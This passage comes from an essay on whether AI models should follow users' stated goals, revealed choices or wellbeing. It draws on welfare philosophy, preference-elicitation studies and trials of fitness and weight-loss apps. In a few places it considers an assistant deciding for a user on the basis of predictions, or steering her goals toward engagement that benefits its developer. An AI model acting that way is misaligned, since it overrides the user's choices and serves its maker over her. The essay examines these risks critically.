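Sugden's alternative is to focus on people's opportunities instead of asking which of their preferences to satisfy. *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004) starts from the intuition that opportunity and responsibility have moral value, whether or not people's preferences are coherent. *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden, 2016) states the criterion for an economy in which people trade goods. An arrangement passes if supply meets demand and people have access to every workable combination of trades that they might all conceivably want. It may withhold only trades that would leave someone with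 the same goods as another available option but less money. Sugden's proof that competitive markets pass does not assume that anyone's choices are consistent.

An assistant that took this view would try to make more choices easy for her. It would help with the report and offer to move the run to Saturday, without hiding either option or making it tedious to reach. A reminder would be acceptable if it gave her useful information. This approach suits the March evening because the assistant doesn't need to know which self is the real one.

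Counting the user's options doesn't tell the assistant which one to mention first, though, and "shall I move your run?" will probably lead to more running than "your run is cancelled". It also doesn't settle what the assistant should do if the option she wants in January would remove options in March. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it takes too little from psychology.

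### What people say and what they choose

If people's stated preferences poorly predict their choices, an assistant has another reason to watch what they do. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to compare imaginary emails and say which they would rather have AI help them answer. The 16 emails covered every combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from a more or less important sender, and routine or novel. Each person made 15 comparisons, for a total of 750, and then ranked the features.

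They ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06, and effort second, at 2.18. In their comparisons, though, urgency had almost no correlation with how much they preferred help, while effort had a correlation of 0.597. Lai and colleagues then used three sets of weights to predict the comparisons.

| Weights on the four features | Comparisons predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Based on people's own rankings | 57.7% |
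| Equal | 58.9% |
| Based on their choices | 61.3% |

The last figure is somewhat inflated because the weights came from the same comparisons used to test them. But a machine-learning model tested on comparisons outside its training data reached 60.5%, which was also better than the weights based on rankings.

This is weaker evidence against declared goals than it might seem. People ranked effort and urgency nearly equally, so their main error was overrating urgency, and nobody was answering real email. More importantly, they were explaining their choices, while the runner is saying what she wants. She could be wrong about why she skips her runs and still be right that she wants to stop.

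Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent learns more about people's preferences from their choices or their instructions, with money at stake. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then choose from 13 new pairs. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received only the person's earlier choices and matched 74% of the new ones. Another received only the instructions and matched 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65%. As few as two earlier choices could be as informative as the instructions.

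The problem seems to be how people write instructions. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent given only those instructions matched 73% of people's choices. Results also varied widely between people, and for 28% their own written instructions worked better. Few could tell which approach worked better for them. Leaving out ties, 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate agent, which is statistically no better than chance.

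An assistant could use this without overruling anyone. If the runner has kept nearly all her morning runs and hardly any of her evening ones, it can show her the record and ask whether she wants to stop planning evening runs. She may not have noticed the pattern, and she could keep her goal while changing how she pursues it.

### From predicting a choice to helping the chooser

Neither study shows that people do better when an assistant goes by their choices. Ellis and Huang score their agents by what people later chose, which makes those choices correct by definition. They note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when present bias makes stated and revealed preferences diverge, but they leave such cases, which are the ones that matter here, to future research. A model given the runner's long record of cancelled runs could predict the next cancellation almost perfectly, but its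 accuracy wouldn't tell us whether cancelling was wise. A model could also predict both prices in the mug experiment to the cent, and we still wouldn't know what the mug was worth to anyone.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account Infante and colleagues discuss at length, argues that people's preferences can be evidence of what is good for them, but that getting what they prefer never in itself makes their lives go well. The evidence is good when people choose with their own good in mind and have reasonable beliefs about it, and worse when they are inattentive, short-sighted or addicted. This view does not require believing in an inner agent. *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* agrees that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, but defends a different standard for judging when they choose badly.

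A defender of present requests can instead give up the claim about benefit and say that the assistant should help with the report because she asked for it, whether or not it does her good. Bernheim takes a similar approach when he says that he and Rangel define welfare directly in terms of choice rather than wellbeing. This position is respectable and probably the defender's strongest, but predictions do little to support it. If her request counts because she made it, a forecast of her request doesn't carry the same weight. An assistant that cancels tomorrow's run because it expects her to ask has made the decision for her, just as it would by refusing to open the report.

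## The case for looking past the declared goal

A user can sincerely resolve in January to run regularly, still hold to that goal in March, and be worse off for keeping it. Running may be hurting her knees, and she may spend most of each run wishing it were over. An assistant won't discover this by paying closer attention to what she says she wants or what she chooses each day, because she may be wrong about running both when she sets the goal and when she decides whether to go. Some people conclude that the assistant should aim directly at her wellbeing and treat her goals as evidence of what would help her. Others want it to help her form better goals and revise old ones, without deciding in advance which goals she should end up with.

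### What makes a life go well

An assistant that aims at wellbeing needs some idea of what wellbeing is. Philosophers use the word to mean whatever is ultimately good for a person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* divides their theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists think that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. If they are right and the user hates running, her goal matters only for the pleasure that better health might bring her later. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give her any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her actually doing it. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel.

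Desire theorists think that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. But adding up satisfied desires isn't enough. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but makes you crave it every morning. Becoming addicted would let you satisfy one more strong desire every day without making your life better. Some theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of a whole life. This version suits declared goals well, since wanting to be a runner is roughly that kind of desire. But it has trouble with the case of a young man who has grown up in a monastery and chooses to stay there. He has no idea what working outside as a cook or a gardener would be like, and he might have been much happier doing it.

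Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics call this elitist. In response, some defenders compromise by saying that these things benefit only people who also want or enjoy them.

On the March evening, a hedonist would ask how the user is likely to feel over the coming weeks, and a desire theorist would ask which of her desires matter most to her. An objective list theorist might ask when she last saw a friend, although she has never mentioned friends to the assistant.

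### An adviser who knows everything

The young monk's problem is ignorance, so an obvious remedy is to ask what he would want if he knew more. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, develops this idea by imagining a version of a person, A, called A+, who reasons perfectly about how to get what she wants and has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her situation. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, supposing that A+ were about to take A's place. Asking what A+ wants for herself wouldn't help, because her needs are different. For example, she has no use for more information.

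Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, an imaginary adviser, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Lonnie-Plus recommends them because he knows those facts.

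An assistant can supply some of the knowledge a user lacks. It probably knows more than she does about knee injuries, for example, and might suggest seeing a physiotherapist before she runs again. But it can only guess what she would say if she knew everything.

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubted that an all-knowing adviser could settle the matter. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes two objections, one of which is that the adviser may care about things the person doesn't. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends their faults and have no empathy for the discomfort this causes. Her adviser must be able to feel that discomfort to understand her options fully, and so may want her to stop. But if she lacks that empathy, it is unclear why the wishes of a more empathetic version of herself should move her.

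Rosati's other objection is that nobody could be such an adviser. Comparing two flavours of ice cream is easy because you remain the same person whichever you eat. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathy for others and a life of deliberate obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change character so completely that no stable personality would be left to prefer one.

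Norlin isn't convinced that Rosati has shown the adviser to be impossible, and he points out that her arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything. Rosati might accept an account based on what a person would want when free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to them. An assistant can get closer to that standard. It could wait until the user isn't rushing to finish a report, tell her what doctors know about running on sore knees, and then see whether she still wants to run.

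### Goals that people have cut down to fit

More information may not help much if she has stopped wanting what she thinks she can't have. The social theorist Jon Elster named this pattern after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people adapt this way unconsciously because it is painful to keep wanting something out of reach. Elster thought this was a problem for anyone who judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since by that measure the fox loses nothing if someone fences off the grapes.

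A declared goal can also be an adaptive preference, one that a person has lowered to fit her circumstances. Suppose a user once hoped for a job that let her get home by six, decided that nobody would give her one, and now says she just wants to stop working at eight. An assistant that reminds her at eight is helping her keep to the lowered goal, and she may not remember lowering it.

Martha Nussbaum argues, in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She relies instead on a list of central human capabilities, many of which people have often preferred not to grant to women. Elsewhere she describes village women who put up with poor conditions until a consciousness-raising programme led them to demand clean water and electricity from their local government. It looks as if the women's desires had shrunk, but they may always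 have preferred clean water and not known that they could do something about it. If so, they needed to hear about their options rather than have their desires corrected.

Adapting can be sensible, too. A runner who takes up swimming after an injury and comes to love it has adjusted what she wants to what she can do. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and uses the person's own appraisal to tell the good ones from the bad. An assistant could apply this by asking a user who wants to finish work by eight whether she would choose that time or only thinks it's the best she can get. If she says she would love to finish at six, the assistant might help her look for another job. If she says she likes her job and doesn't mind the hours, it should leave the matter alone.

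### Training on how people feel now

Preference training could make it harder for assistants to do any of this. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), uses the term "alignment myopia" for focusing on immediate preferences and giving too little attention to later consequences. The paper compares the early benefits of AI with possible long-term drawbacks in four areas of life.

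| Area | What users may gain soon | What they may lose over time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort, faster work, help with skills they lack | Critical thinking, memory and expertise |
| Relationships | Advice, practice and company | Social skills and patience with other people |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | Resilience, if they come to depend on the AI |
| Identity and agency | Confidence and room to explore who they are | Trust in their own judgment and a sense that their work is theirs |

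Denton and colleagues reviewed other people's research and ran no trial of their own. The evidence they cite varies in strength. One study followed cancer specialists for a year and found that early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise, but researchers have only warned about some of the wider effects on society, and nobody has measured them. Some of the evidence is also mixed. For example, AI companions may improve the long-term wellbeing of people who already have a moderate social network. Denton and colleagues don't claim that training methods alone cause the harms, and their review doesn't show how much better people would do with an assistant trained differently.

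The same worry applies to an assistant that serves declared goals. Suppose a user resolves in January to run three times a week, and the assistant plans every run, moves her meetings and lays out her week. She might keep the resolution all year while gradually losing the ability to organise her own time. Anyone who judged the assistant only by her resolution would count this as a success and miss the loss.

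Denton and colleagues describe a similar problem in the design of recommendation systems. When clicks proved a poor measure of what users wanted, designers turned to "long-term value". But they mostly measured it by whether people kept using the platform, which can mislead them just as the length of a visit can.

### Who decides what is good for her?

If an assistant looks past a user's goal to her wellbeing, someone has to decide what her wellbeing consists of. Denton and colleagues accept that people and cultures have different standards, and they don't want to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are promoting, over what period and according to which values, but they leave open who should choose those values.

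The developer could choose what counts as good for the user, but some users will think that working late for their family's sake is a fine way to spend an evening. If the user chooses, the assistant is relying on her opinion again, which may be no better informed than her goal. Railton's answer is that a person's good is what A+, a fully informed version of her, would want her to want. This is attractive because it depends on facts about each person, and Railton expects different lives to suit different people. But nobody can consult A+, so the developer's model would have to guess what she would say, and users couldn't check the guess.

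This matters less when all the theories lead to the same conclusion. A fifth night with almost no sleep is bad for the user if wellbeing is pleasure, very probably bad if it is getting what she most wants, and bad according to any sensible list of what is good for people. The assistant can tell her so without endorsing any one of them. But if she asks whether to accept a promotion that will leave her little time for her friends, a hedonist and a list theorist might well disagree, and so might two hedonists. In that case, the assistant would do better to help her think through the choice than to work out the answer for her.

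Having a theory of wellbeing doesn't commit anyone to imposing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could have a highly elitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalistic interference. An assistant could likewise use its best estimate of a user's wellbeing to decide what to mention, then let the user decide what to do. It would still have some influence, since it would choose which facts the user hears.

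### When a number takes over

An assistant may be able to help without a theory of wellbeing if it can notice when a goal has stopped serving its purpose. A relative of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen went on holiday to Europe with two friends, hoping for operas and long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily step target.

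In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a process he considers common and rather sad, which he calls value capture. Someone starts with values that are rich or still half-formed. She then finds in her surroundings a simple version of one of them, often a number, and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it to her own life. She may still say that she cares about health, but she judges whether she is healthy by her step count.

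A number can be a useful tool as long as the person using it keeps checking it against what they wanted in the first place. Nguyen describes wearing a Fitbit for a few months and then asking whether he is happier, whether his body works better, and whether he should change the target or drop it. He suspects that many cases of value capture begin this way and that people gradually stop checking.

Nguyen's worry applies even when people consent to the goal. People often buy a Fitbit because they want it to push them, and it may well get them walking. Nguyen compares them to someone who clicks "agree" on a software licence, consenting to the whole package without any say in the details. As a result, the goal doesn't fit them. He found this out as a rock climber, when he followed the usual aim of moving up the difficulty scale and was miserable. When he began looking for elegant climbs and trying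 to move gracefully on them, he came home restored and happy. If he had never questioned the scale, he might have concluded that he disliked climbing.

Nguyen argues mostly from cases, but he also draws on a study of American law schools by two sociologists, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine started ranking the schools, applicants often thought hard about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. He doesn't think value capture is always wrong, since a ready-made goal saves time and effort. *The Value of Value Capture* also offers some reason for optimism about game-like tools, even in modest uses such as getting fit or sharing housework more fairly.

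When a user resolves to run three times a week, the number can displace her reason for running. She may have picked it up from a magazine, and it doesn't reflect why she wanted to run, but it is the part of her resolution that an assistant can most easily check. If the assistant tells her every Sunday that she has managed two runs out of three, she may start going out for joyless runs on bad knees to improve her score. So an assistant that tries hard to serve a declared goal could make the goal worse. It could reduce the risk by occasionally asking what running is doing for her, and by being as ready to change the target as to report on it.

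### Wanting to want something new

Some people declare goals that they don't yet fully understand. The philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* is about people who are trying to acquire a value, such as a student who takes a music class to learn to love music that currently bores her. The student can't fully explain why the music is worth loving, because she is taking the class to learn that. Nguyen notes that on Callard's view this process has to start with a desire to become the kind of person who has the value.

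The user may be an aspirant of this sort. If she declared her goal because she would like to become someone who enjoys running, her disliking it in March doesn't tell the assistant much. She also can't say exactly what she is aiming at. An assistant that only counts her runs misses the point of the goal, but dropping the goal because she is unhappy would be giving up too early. The assistant might do more good by suggesting different ways to run. Nguyen found long-distance running calming and trail running thrilling, and someone who has tried only one doesn't know whether she likes the other.

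L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* examines choices that are harder to undo. Her best-known example is having a child. People can't know what it will be like for them until they do it, and it may change what they care about, so they can't decide just by imagining whether they would like it. This is close to Rosati's problem with the all-knowing adviser. Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover what their new life will be like and who they will become. A user thinking about leaving her profession to join a monastery faces this kind of choice, and her assistant has no basis for telling her that she will be glad she did. Running is an easier case because a user can try it for six weeks and then stop.

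### Testing whether assistants help people work out what they want

Researchers have started to test a similar idea with much smaller choices. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that developers usually assume users know what they want and only need to be asked. Someone buying her first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, so she can't say how much she wants. She can state some preferences straight away, such as her budget, but she may discover others only when she sees examples, and still others only after someone explains a technical point.

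Saracay and colleagues built a test in which AI models advise shoppers played by another language model. Each shopper has a particular item in mind but at first knows only a few of the features that matter to her. The adviser gets up to five turns of conversation, searches a catalogue, and recommends five items. It succeeds if the shopper then picks the right one. The test uses 100 shoppers for each of three catalogues (clothes, films and books).

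The best scores among the five models were 56% on clothes, reached by GPT-5.2, 46% on films and 20% on books. The advisers could mostly find the items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to help the shopper work them out. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none volunteered technical explanations. One in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something she had already said. When Saracay and colleagues rewrote the advisers' descriptions of example items to mention every feature in the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%, so a fairly crude change in what the adviser tells people can help. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

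In one study, 25 people were asked to imagine shopping for a sweater. All of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

A user who asks what she should do with her evenings may likewise need to see what a few different weeks would look like before she can answer a question about them. But unlike her, the simulated shopper has a right answer from the start, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The shopper also permanently keeps any preference it forms, whereas people who revise their goals must be able to drop old ones.

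Real people changed their minds in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. In its first experiment, 21 people watched simulated farmers gather apples on a grid and explained whether one of them was behaving respectfully. A language model identified the features each person seemed to be using, such as whether the farmer stayed on its own land, suggested others they might have overlooked, and prompted them to explain whether these mattered and why. A language model then used the whole conversation to predict how that person would judge new scenes. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful scenes, was 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective conversation. In a second experiment, with nine people and dilemmas for a self-driving car, the figures were 65% and 53%, although with so few people the true gain could be much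 smaller.

The conversations seem to have helped people express their views, but they also influenced those views. Several participants reconsidered their idea of respect after the model suggested alternatives. Because participants judged the test scenes after the conversation, part of the improvement may have come from the model predicting views it had helped to form.

### When help becomes steering

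Even a careful assistant can't avoid influencing what its users want. Railton observed that merely reflecting on your preferences tends to change the ones you express, so even a neutral question about why a user runs may affect whether she keeps running. Anyone who objects to steering therefore has to object to a particular kind of influence rather than to all influence.

Nguyen's account of learning to love jazz suggests a way to tell whether an assistant is helping its user or steering them. A friend taught him what to listen for, and he needed her help to get started. But he thinks she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she valued, because she wanted him to develop his own taste. By this standard, an assistant is helping if its user could easily end up with a goal it never suggested. If its questions all lead to the same goal, it is steering the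 user.

It's hard to tell from one conversation whether an assistant is steering a user's goals, because a user who adopts its suggestion may just think it's a good one. A developer could get a better idea by comparing many users. If ten thousand people arrive with vague hopes of getting fit and nearly all of them leave with a step target, the assistant is probably steering them. The apple experiment does fairly well on this test, since people used 12 different features to judge respect and only one pair of participants relied on the same set. But each participant had only one short conversation. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that longer use can shift people's self-image towards the chatbot's personality, and that people are largely unaware of the change. If so, a user might sincerely approve of her revised goals without realising how much the assistant had shaped them.

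It also matters who wanted the goal revised. If a user says she would like to become more outdoorsy and asks for suggestions, an assistant that offers several is doing what she wanted. If she has said only that she wants to run, and the assistant keeps asking whether running is right for her, the revision is the assistant's idea. She should be most suspicious when the new goal benefits the developer. An assistant that persuades her to replace her runs with daily check-ins with it might be right that running is bad for her knees, but its developer also gains from every check-in.

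## Do apps and trackers help people reach their goals?

An assistant that brings up a user's runs every week will sometimes annoy her, which is worth it only if she ends up running more. The case for acting on declared goals therefore depends on whether reminders and step counts work. If they change very little, people who think the assistant should just do as she asks can say it is pestering her for nothing. Researchers have spent more than a decade testing apps and wearable trackers, mostly on people who want to lose weight or move more. These goals are easier to study than becoming calmer or writing better because a scale or a motion sensor can measure the result.

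### How the techniques are meant to work

Psychologists call the ingredients of such programmes behaviour-change techniques. These techniques are meant to close the gap between what people intend and what they do. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of 47 experiments in which a medium-to-large change in people's intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in their behaviour. So a New Year's resolution alone probably won't get the user very far.

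Goal setting gives a user a standard, such as three runs a week. Self-monitoring means recording one's own behaviour or body, by hand or with a device, in order to change it. According to control theory in psychology, the two work together. She compares her record with the standard, sees on Friday that she is a run short, and makes more effort. With feedback, she has to do less of the comparing herself. A reminder brings the goal to mind when she could act on it, and an if-then plan sets up a reminder in advance. If she plans to put on her running shoes when it's seven o'clock on Tuesday, she doesn't have to decide then whether to do it.

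Incentives change what she gains from a run. In the earlier example of present bias, a run felt worth −1.2 on the day, so any immediate reward worth more than 1.2 would get her to run. A reward that came weeks later would have to be worth more than 2, because she would count it at only 60% of its value.

*Behavior Change Resources Used in Mobile App–Based Interventions* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for these techniques in 29 trials that randomly assigned who got a weight-loss app. The table lists some of the techniques and how many trials used each.

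| Technique | Trials using it in the app group | Trials using it in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own behaviour | 25 | 7 |
| Instructions on what to do | 24 | 18 |
| Feedback on behaviour | 20 | 2 |
| Setting a goal for behaviour | 19 | 8 |
| Planning how to act | 15 | 6 |
| Prompts and reminders | 13 | 2 |
| Material rewards for behaviour | 3 | 0 |

The typical app combined about eight techniques, so a trial of one app can rarely show which techniques caused any benefit. These trials provide little evidence about how well reminders work alone, and a reminder is most of what the assistant offers on the March evening.

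### What recent reviews of weight-loss apps find

*Mobile and Web Apps for Weight Management in Overweight and Obese Adults* (Couto and de Almeida, 2025) is an umbrella review, which combines the results of earlier reviews, in this case 11 covering 62,407 participants. On average, people who got a smartphone app lost 1.32 kg more than people who got usual care or minimal help. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 2.54 kg, so the true average could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Results also varied a lot between studies. Couto and de Almeida estimate that 86% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so 1.32 kg is an average over apps and users that may have little in common.

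They conclude that apps work and that the evidence on websites is inconclusive. But the estimates for websites were 1.30 kg with human contact and 1.15 kg without, close to the figure for apps. The website estimates were less precise and their confidence intervals included zero, which is a weak reason for choosing an app over a website.

Li and colleagues pooled 28 of their 29 trials and found a similar loss of 1.45 kg (95% CI 0.89 to 2.01). They judged 15 of the 29 trials to be at high risk of bias, often because the published report didn't explain how the researchers had kept group assignments hidden beforehand. Without the high-risk trials, the loss was 1.24 kg. The effect is probably real but small. For someone who weighs 90 kg, it is about 1.5% of body weight, while studies usually find a clear fall in weight-related illness after a loss of 5% to 10%.

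Li and colleagues' findings on exercise are less encouraging for the runner. In the six trials that measured moderate or vigorous activity, people with an app did 0.69 fewer minutes of it a day than people without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that many of the apps help users record their activity but do little to encourage it. App users also reported eating slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance too, so the weight loss remains partly unexplained.

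Apps that combined more techniques seemed to do better. People lost 1.83 kg in trials with eight or more techniques and 0.61 kg in trials with fewer. They lost 1.82 kg with apps that covered both diet and exercise, and 0.24 kg with apps that covered only one. But nobody assigned these features at random, and the fuller programmes may have done better because they had more funding or more contact with staff.

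### After six months and after a year

A declared goal such as running three times a week has no end date, so it matters whether these effects last. Li and colleagues found a loss of 1.12 kg in trials of up to three months, 2.50 kg in trials of six months, and only 0.47 kg in the four longer trials, where the confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.65 kg to a gain of 0.71 kg. They think the effect peaks at around six months and then declines as people stop following the programme. That is plausible, but they compared different trials of different apps rather than following the same people over time.

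Couto and de Almeida found that programmes of up to six months produced a weight loss of 1.06 kg and those of a year or more produced a loss of 1.13 kg, so their figures don't show a smaller effect in longer programmes. The two losses are almost equal, but only the second was statistically significant.

*The Role of Mobile Apps in Obesity Management* (Pujia, Ferro and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 trials, with 1,717 participants, of apps used without any extra device. At four to six months, weight loss was 0.33 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's scores spread), a fairly small effect. The paper says that the benefit appears limited beyond six months and that people tend to regain weight, but its estimate for nine to twelve months was larger, at 0.52 SD. That estimate came from two trials that disagreed sharply, and the true effect could be anything from a large loss to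 a slight gain, so it can't show whether the benefit fades or lasts.

Apps seem to work better for people with type 2 diabetes. *Mobile Health Interventions for Individuals with Type 2 Diabetes* (Gomez-Garcia, Maher and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials of overweight people who had diabetes or, in a few cases, were close to it. After six to twelve months, participants in the app programmes had lost 2.47 kg more than the comparison groups. Most of the programmes provided coaching through the app, and the patients had an urgent medical reason to take part. Either could explain the difference, and neither applies to someone who tells a chatbot she would like to run more.

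### What recording and tracking do

There is better evidence that keeping a record helps. Harkin and colleagues found 138 experiments, with 19,951 participants, that randomly assigned some people to a programme meant to make them monitor their progress. The programmes made people monitor much more often and improved their success in reaching goals by 0.40 SD (95% CI 0.32 to 0.48). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the monitoring group did better than about 66% of the comparison group. Many of the programmes also included other techniques, but people's success improved more when their monitoring increased more, which suggests that the monitoring itself contributed.

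The effect was larger when people wrote their progress down and when they reported it to others or made it public. A user who tells her assistant about each run is keeping a record, but this may not work as well as reporting to other people, since part of the effect may come from not wanting to look bad in front of them.

In one experiment that Harkin and colleagues describe, dieters who left their chocolate wrappers on the table ate fewer chocolates than dieters who dropped them into a half-full wastebasket. But recording can also backfire. In another experiment, people who used a meter to monitor their exposure to ultraviolet light spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn than people without one, perhaps because the meter reassured them that they could stay out longer. A runner who sees that she has logged two runs by Wednesday might likewise decide that she has earned a rest.

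Ferguson, Olds and colleagues (2022) give the most favourable summary of wearable trackers in *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health*. They examined 39 reviews with 163,992 participants of all ages and concluded that trackers lead people to take about 1,800 more steps and walk about 40 minutes more each day, and to lose about 1 kg. They consider the benefit lasting and the evidence good enough to recommend trackers.

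Yet they also rated 34 of the 39 reviews "critically low" for confidence. Some common faults were in reporting, such as not publishing the full search terms, and a review with those faults can still be right. One of the few reviews with a better rating, on older adults, found an increase in activity of 0.54 SD, so the effect doesn't seem to be due to the weaker reviews. *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications*, a review of trials in older adults with health conditions, also found more activity, but left uncertain whether the increase lasts over the very long term. Research on nutrition apps has similar weaknesses. Giardina, Zarcone and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Health Through Digital Lifelong Prevention*, rated 19 of 27 reviews low or critically low.

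### A wearable that went with less weight loss

The best-known disappointing result comes from the IDEA trial, which Jakicic, Davis and colleagues (2016) describe in *Effect of Wearable Technology Combined With a Lifestyle Intervention*. They recruited 471 overweight adults aged 18 to 35 between 2010 and 2012. For the first six months, everyone followed a low-calorie diet, worked up to 300 minutes of exercise a week, attended weekly group sessions and kept a diary that staff read and commented on. After that, everyone also got phone calls and text messages, and the two groups' treatment began to differ. One group recorded diet and exercise on a website, while the other got an upper-arm device that measured activity automatically and included software for recording food.

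Jakicic and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 2.3 kg advantage for the device, but they found a disadvantage of nearly the same size.

| Average weight loss since the start | Website group | Device group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, before the device | 8.6 kg | 8.0 kg |
| 12 months | 8.3 kg | 6.7 kg |
| 18 months | 7.3 kg | 5.4 kg |
| 24 months | 5.9 kg | 3.5 kg |

At two years, the device group had lost 2.4 kg less than the comparison group (95% CI 1.0 to 3.7). Jakicic and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in diet or exercise and don't know why the device group did worse.

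Both groups tracked, so the trial doesn't show that tracking makes people gain weight. It compared an automatic record with one that people typed in themselves. Harkin and colleagues' finding about writing progress down suggests one possible explanation: filling in the record makes people think about it, and a sensor lets them stop. The trial didn't test this. People also didn't use the device much. Of the 237 in the device group, 191 wore it for at least a day, and half of those wore it on 170 days or fewer out of about 18 months. On a typical day of use, they wore it for about four hours. Newer devices are easier to wear, and the American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Technology Combined With Lifestyle Intervention for Long-Term Weight Loss* (2016) takes the result as a reason to find out who benefits from wearables and when to introduce them.

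The result suggests that an assistant could take over too much. If it reads the runner's watch, logs her runs and updates her plan, it saves her a chore, but doing that chore herself may have been helping her reach her goal.

### What happens when rewards stop

*Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity* (Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues, 2016) tested Fitbits with and without rewards on 800 employees of 13 organisations in Singapore. A quarter of them got no tracker. The others got a Fitbit, either alone, with cash, or with donations to a charity they chose. The cash and charity groups earned S$15 for a week with at least 50,000 steps and S$30 (about US$22) for a week with at least 70,000. The rewards stopped after six months, and the researchers measured everyone again at twelve months.

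The table shows how many more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity each group did per week than the group without a tracker. Only stretches of at least ten minutes counted.

| Group | At 6 months | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fitbit only | 16 (not significant) | 37 |
| Fitbit and charity | 21 | 32 |
| Fitbit and cash | 29 | 15 (not significant) |

Cash produced the best results while the payments lasted but the worst after they ended. By twelve months, people who had received it were doing 23 fewer minutes of activity a week than people who had only had the Fitbit. One explanation is that they had come to see walking as something they were paid for. The group without a tracker became less active over the year, and the Fitbit alone mainly prevented that decline. No group improved in weight, blood pressure or any other health measure at either assessment.

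Participants received the money every four to six weeks, which is a poor schedule if present bias is the problem. An app that paid people at the end of each walk might help more, at least until the payments stopped.

*Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 digital programmes to encourage exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists designed the four-week programmes, and the gyms' own records showed who turned up. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful gave people a tiny bonus for coming back after they had missed a planned workout. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

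Only 8% of the programmes, or about four, had a significant effect after the four weeks were over. Each programme had only about 1,100 people, so Milkman and colleagues could easily have missed small effects that lasted. Still, the result should disappoint anyone who hoped that a month of encouragement would create a habit. The winning programme suggests that when the user cancels a run on the March evening, the assistant could accept that decision and concentrate on making the next run attractive.

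### Changing a trait people chose

Some people declare goals for their character, such as becoming more outgoing or better organised. In *Changing Personality Traits With the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (2021), Stieger and colleagues tested an app for such goals on 1,523 people. Each participant picked a trait to increase or decrease and used the app for three months, while a comparison group waited a month before starting.

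People reported changing in the direction they had chosen. Those who wanted more of a trait rated themselves 0.52 SD higher on it, and those who wanted less rated themselves 0.58 SD lower. The changes were still there three months after the programme ended, a better record than most of the gym programmes had. But people who have spent three months trying to become more outgoing may describe themselves as more outgoing even if they behave no differently. Stieger and colleagues therefore also asked friends, relatives and partners, who noticed an increase of 0.35 SD in people who had wanted one but no significant change in people who had wanted a decrease.

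Of these trials, this one is the most relevant to declared goals, because the participants chose their own aims. Its results are encouraging but seriously limited, because the comparison group waited only a month for the app. Nobody knows how much people would have changed without it over the rest of the programme and the follow-up.

### Most people stop using them

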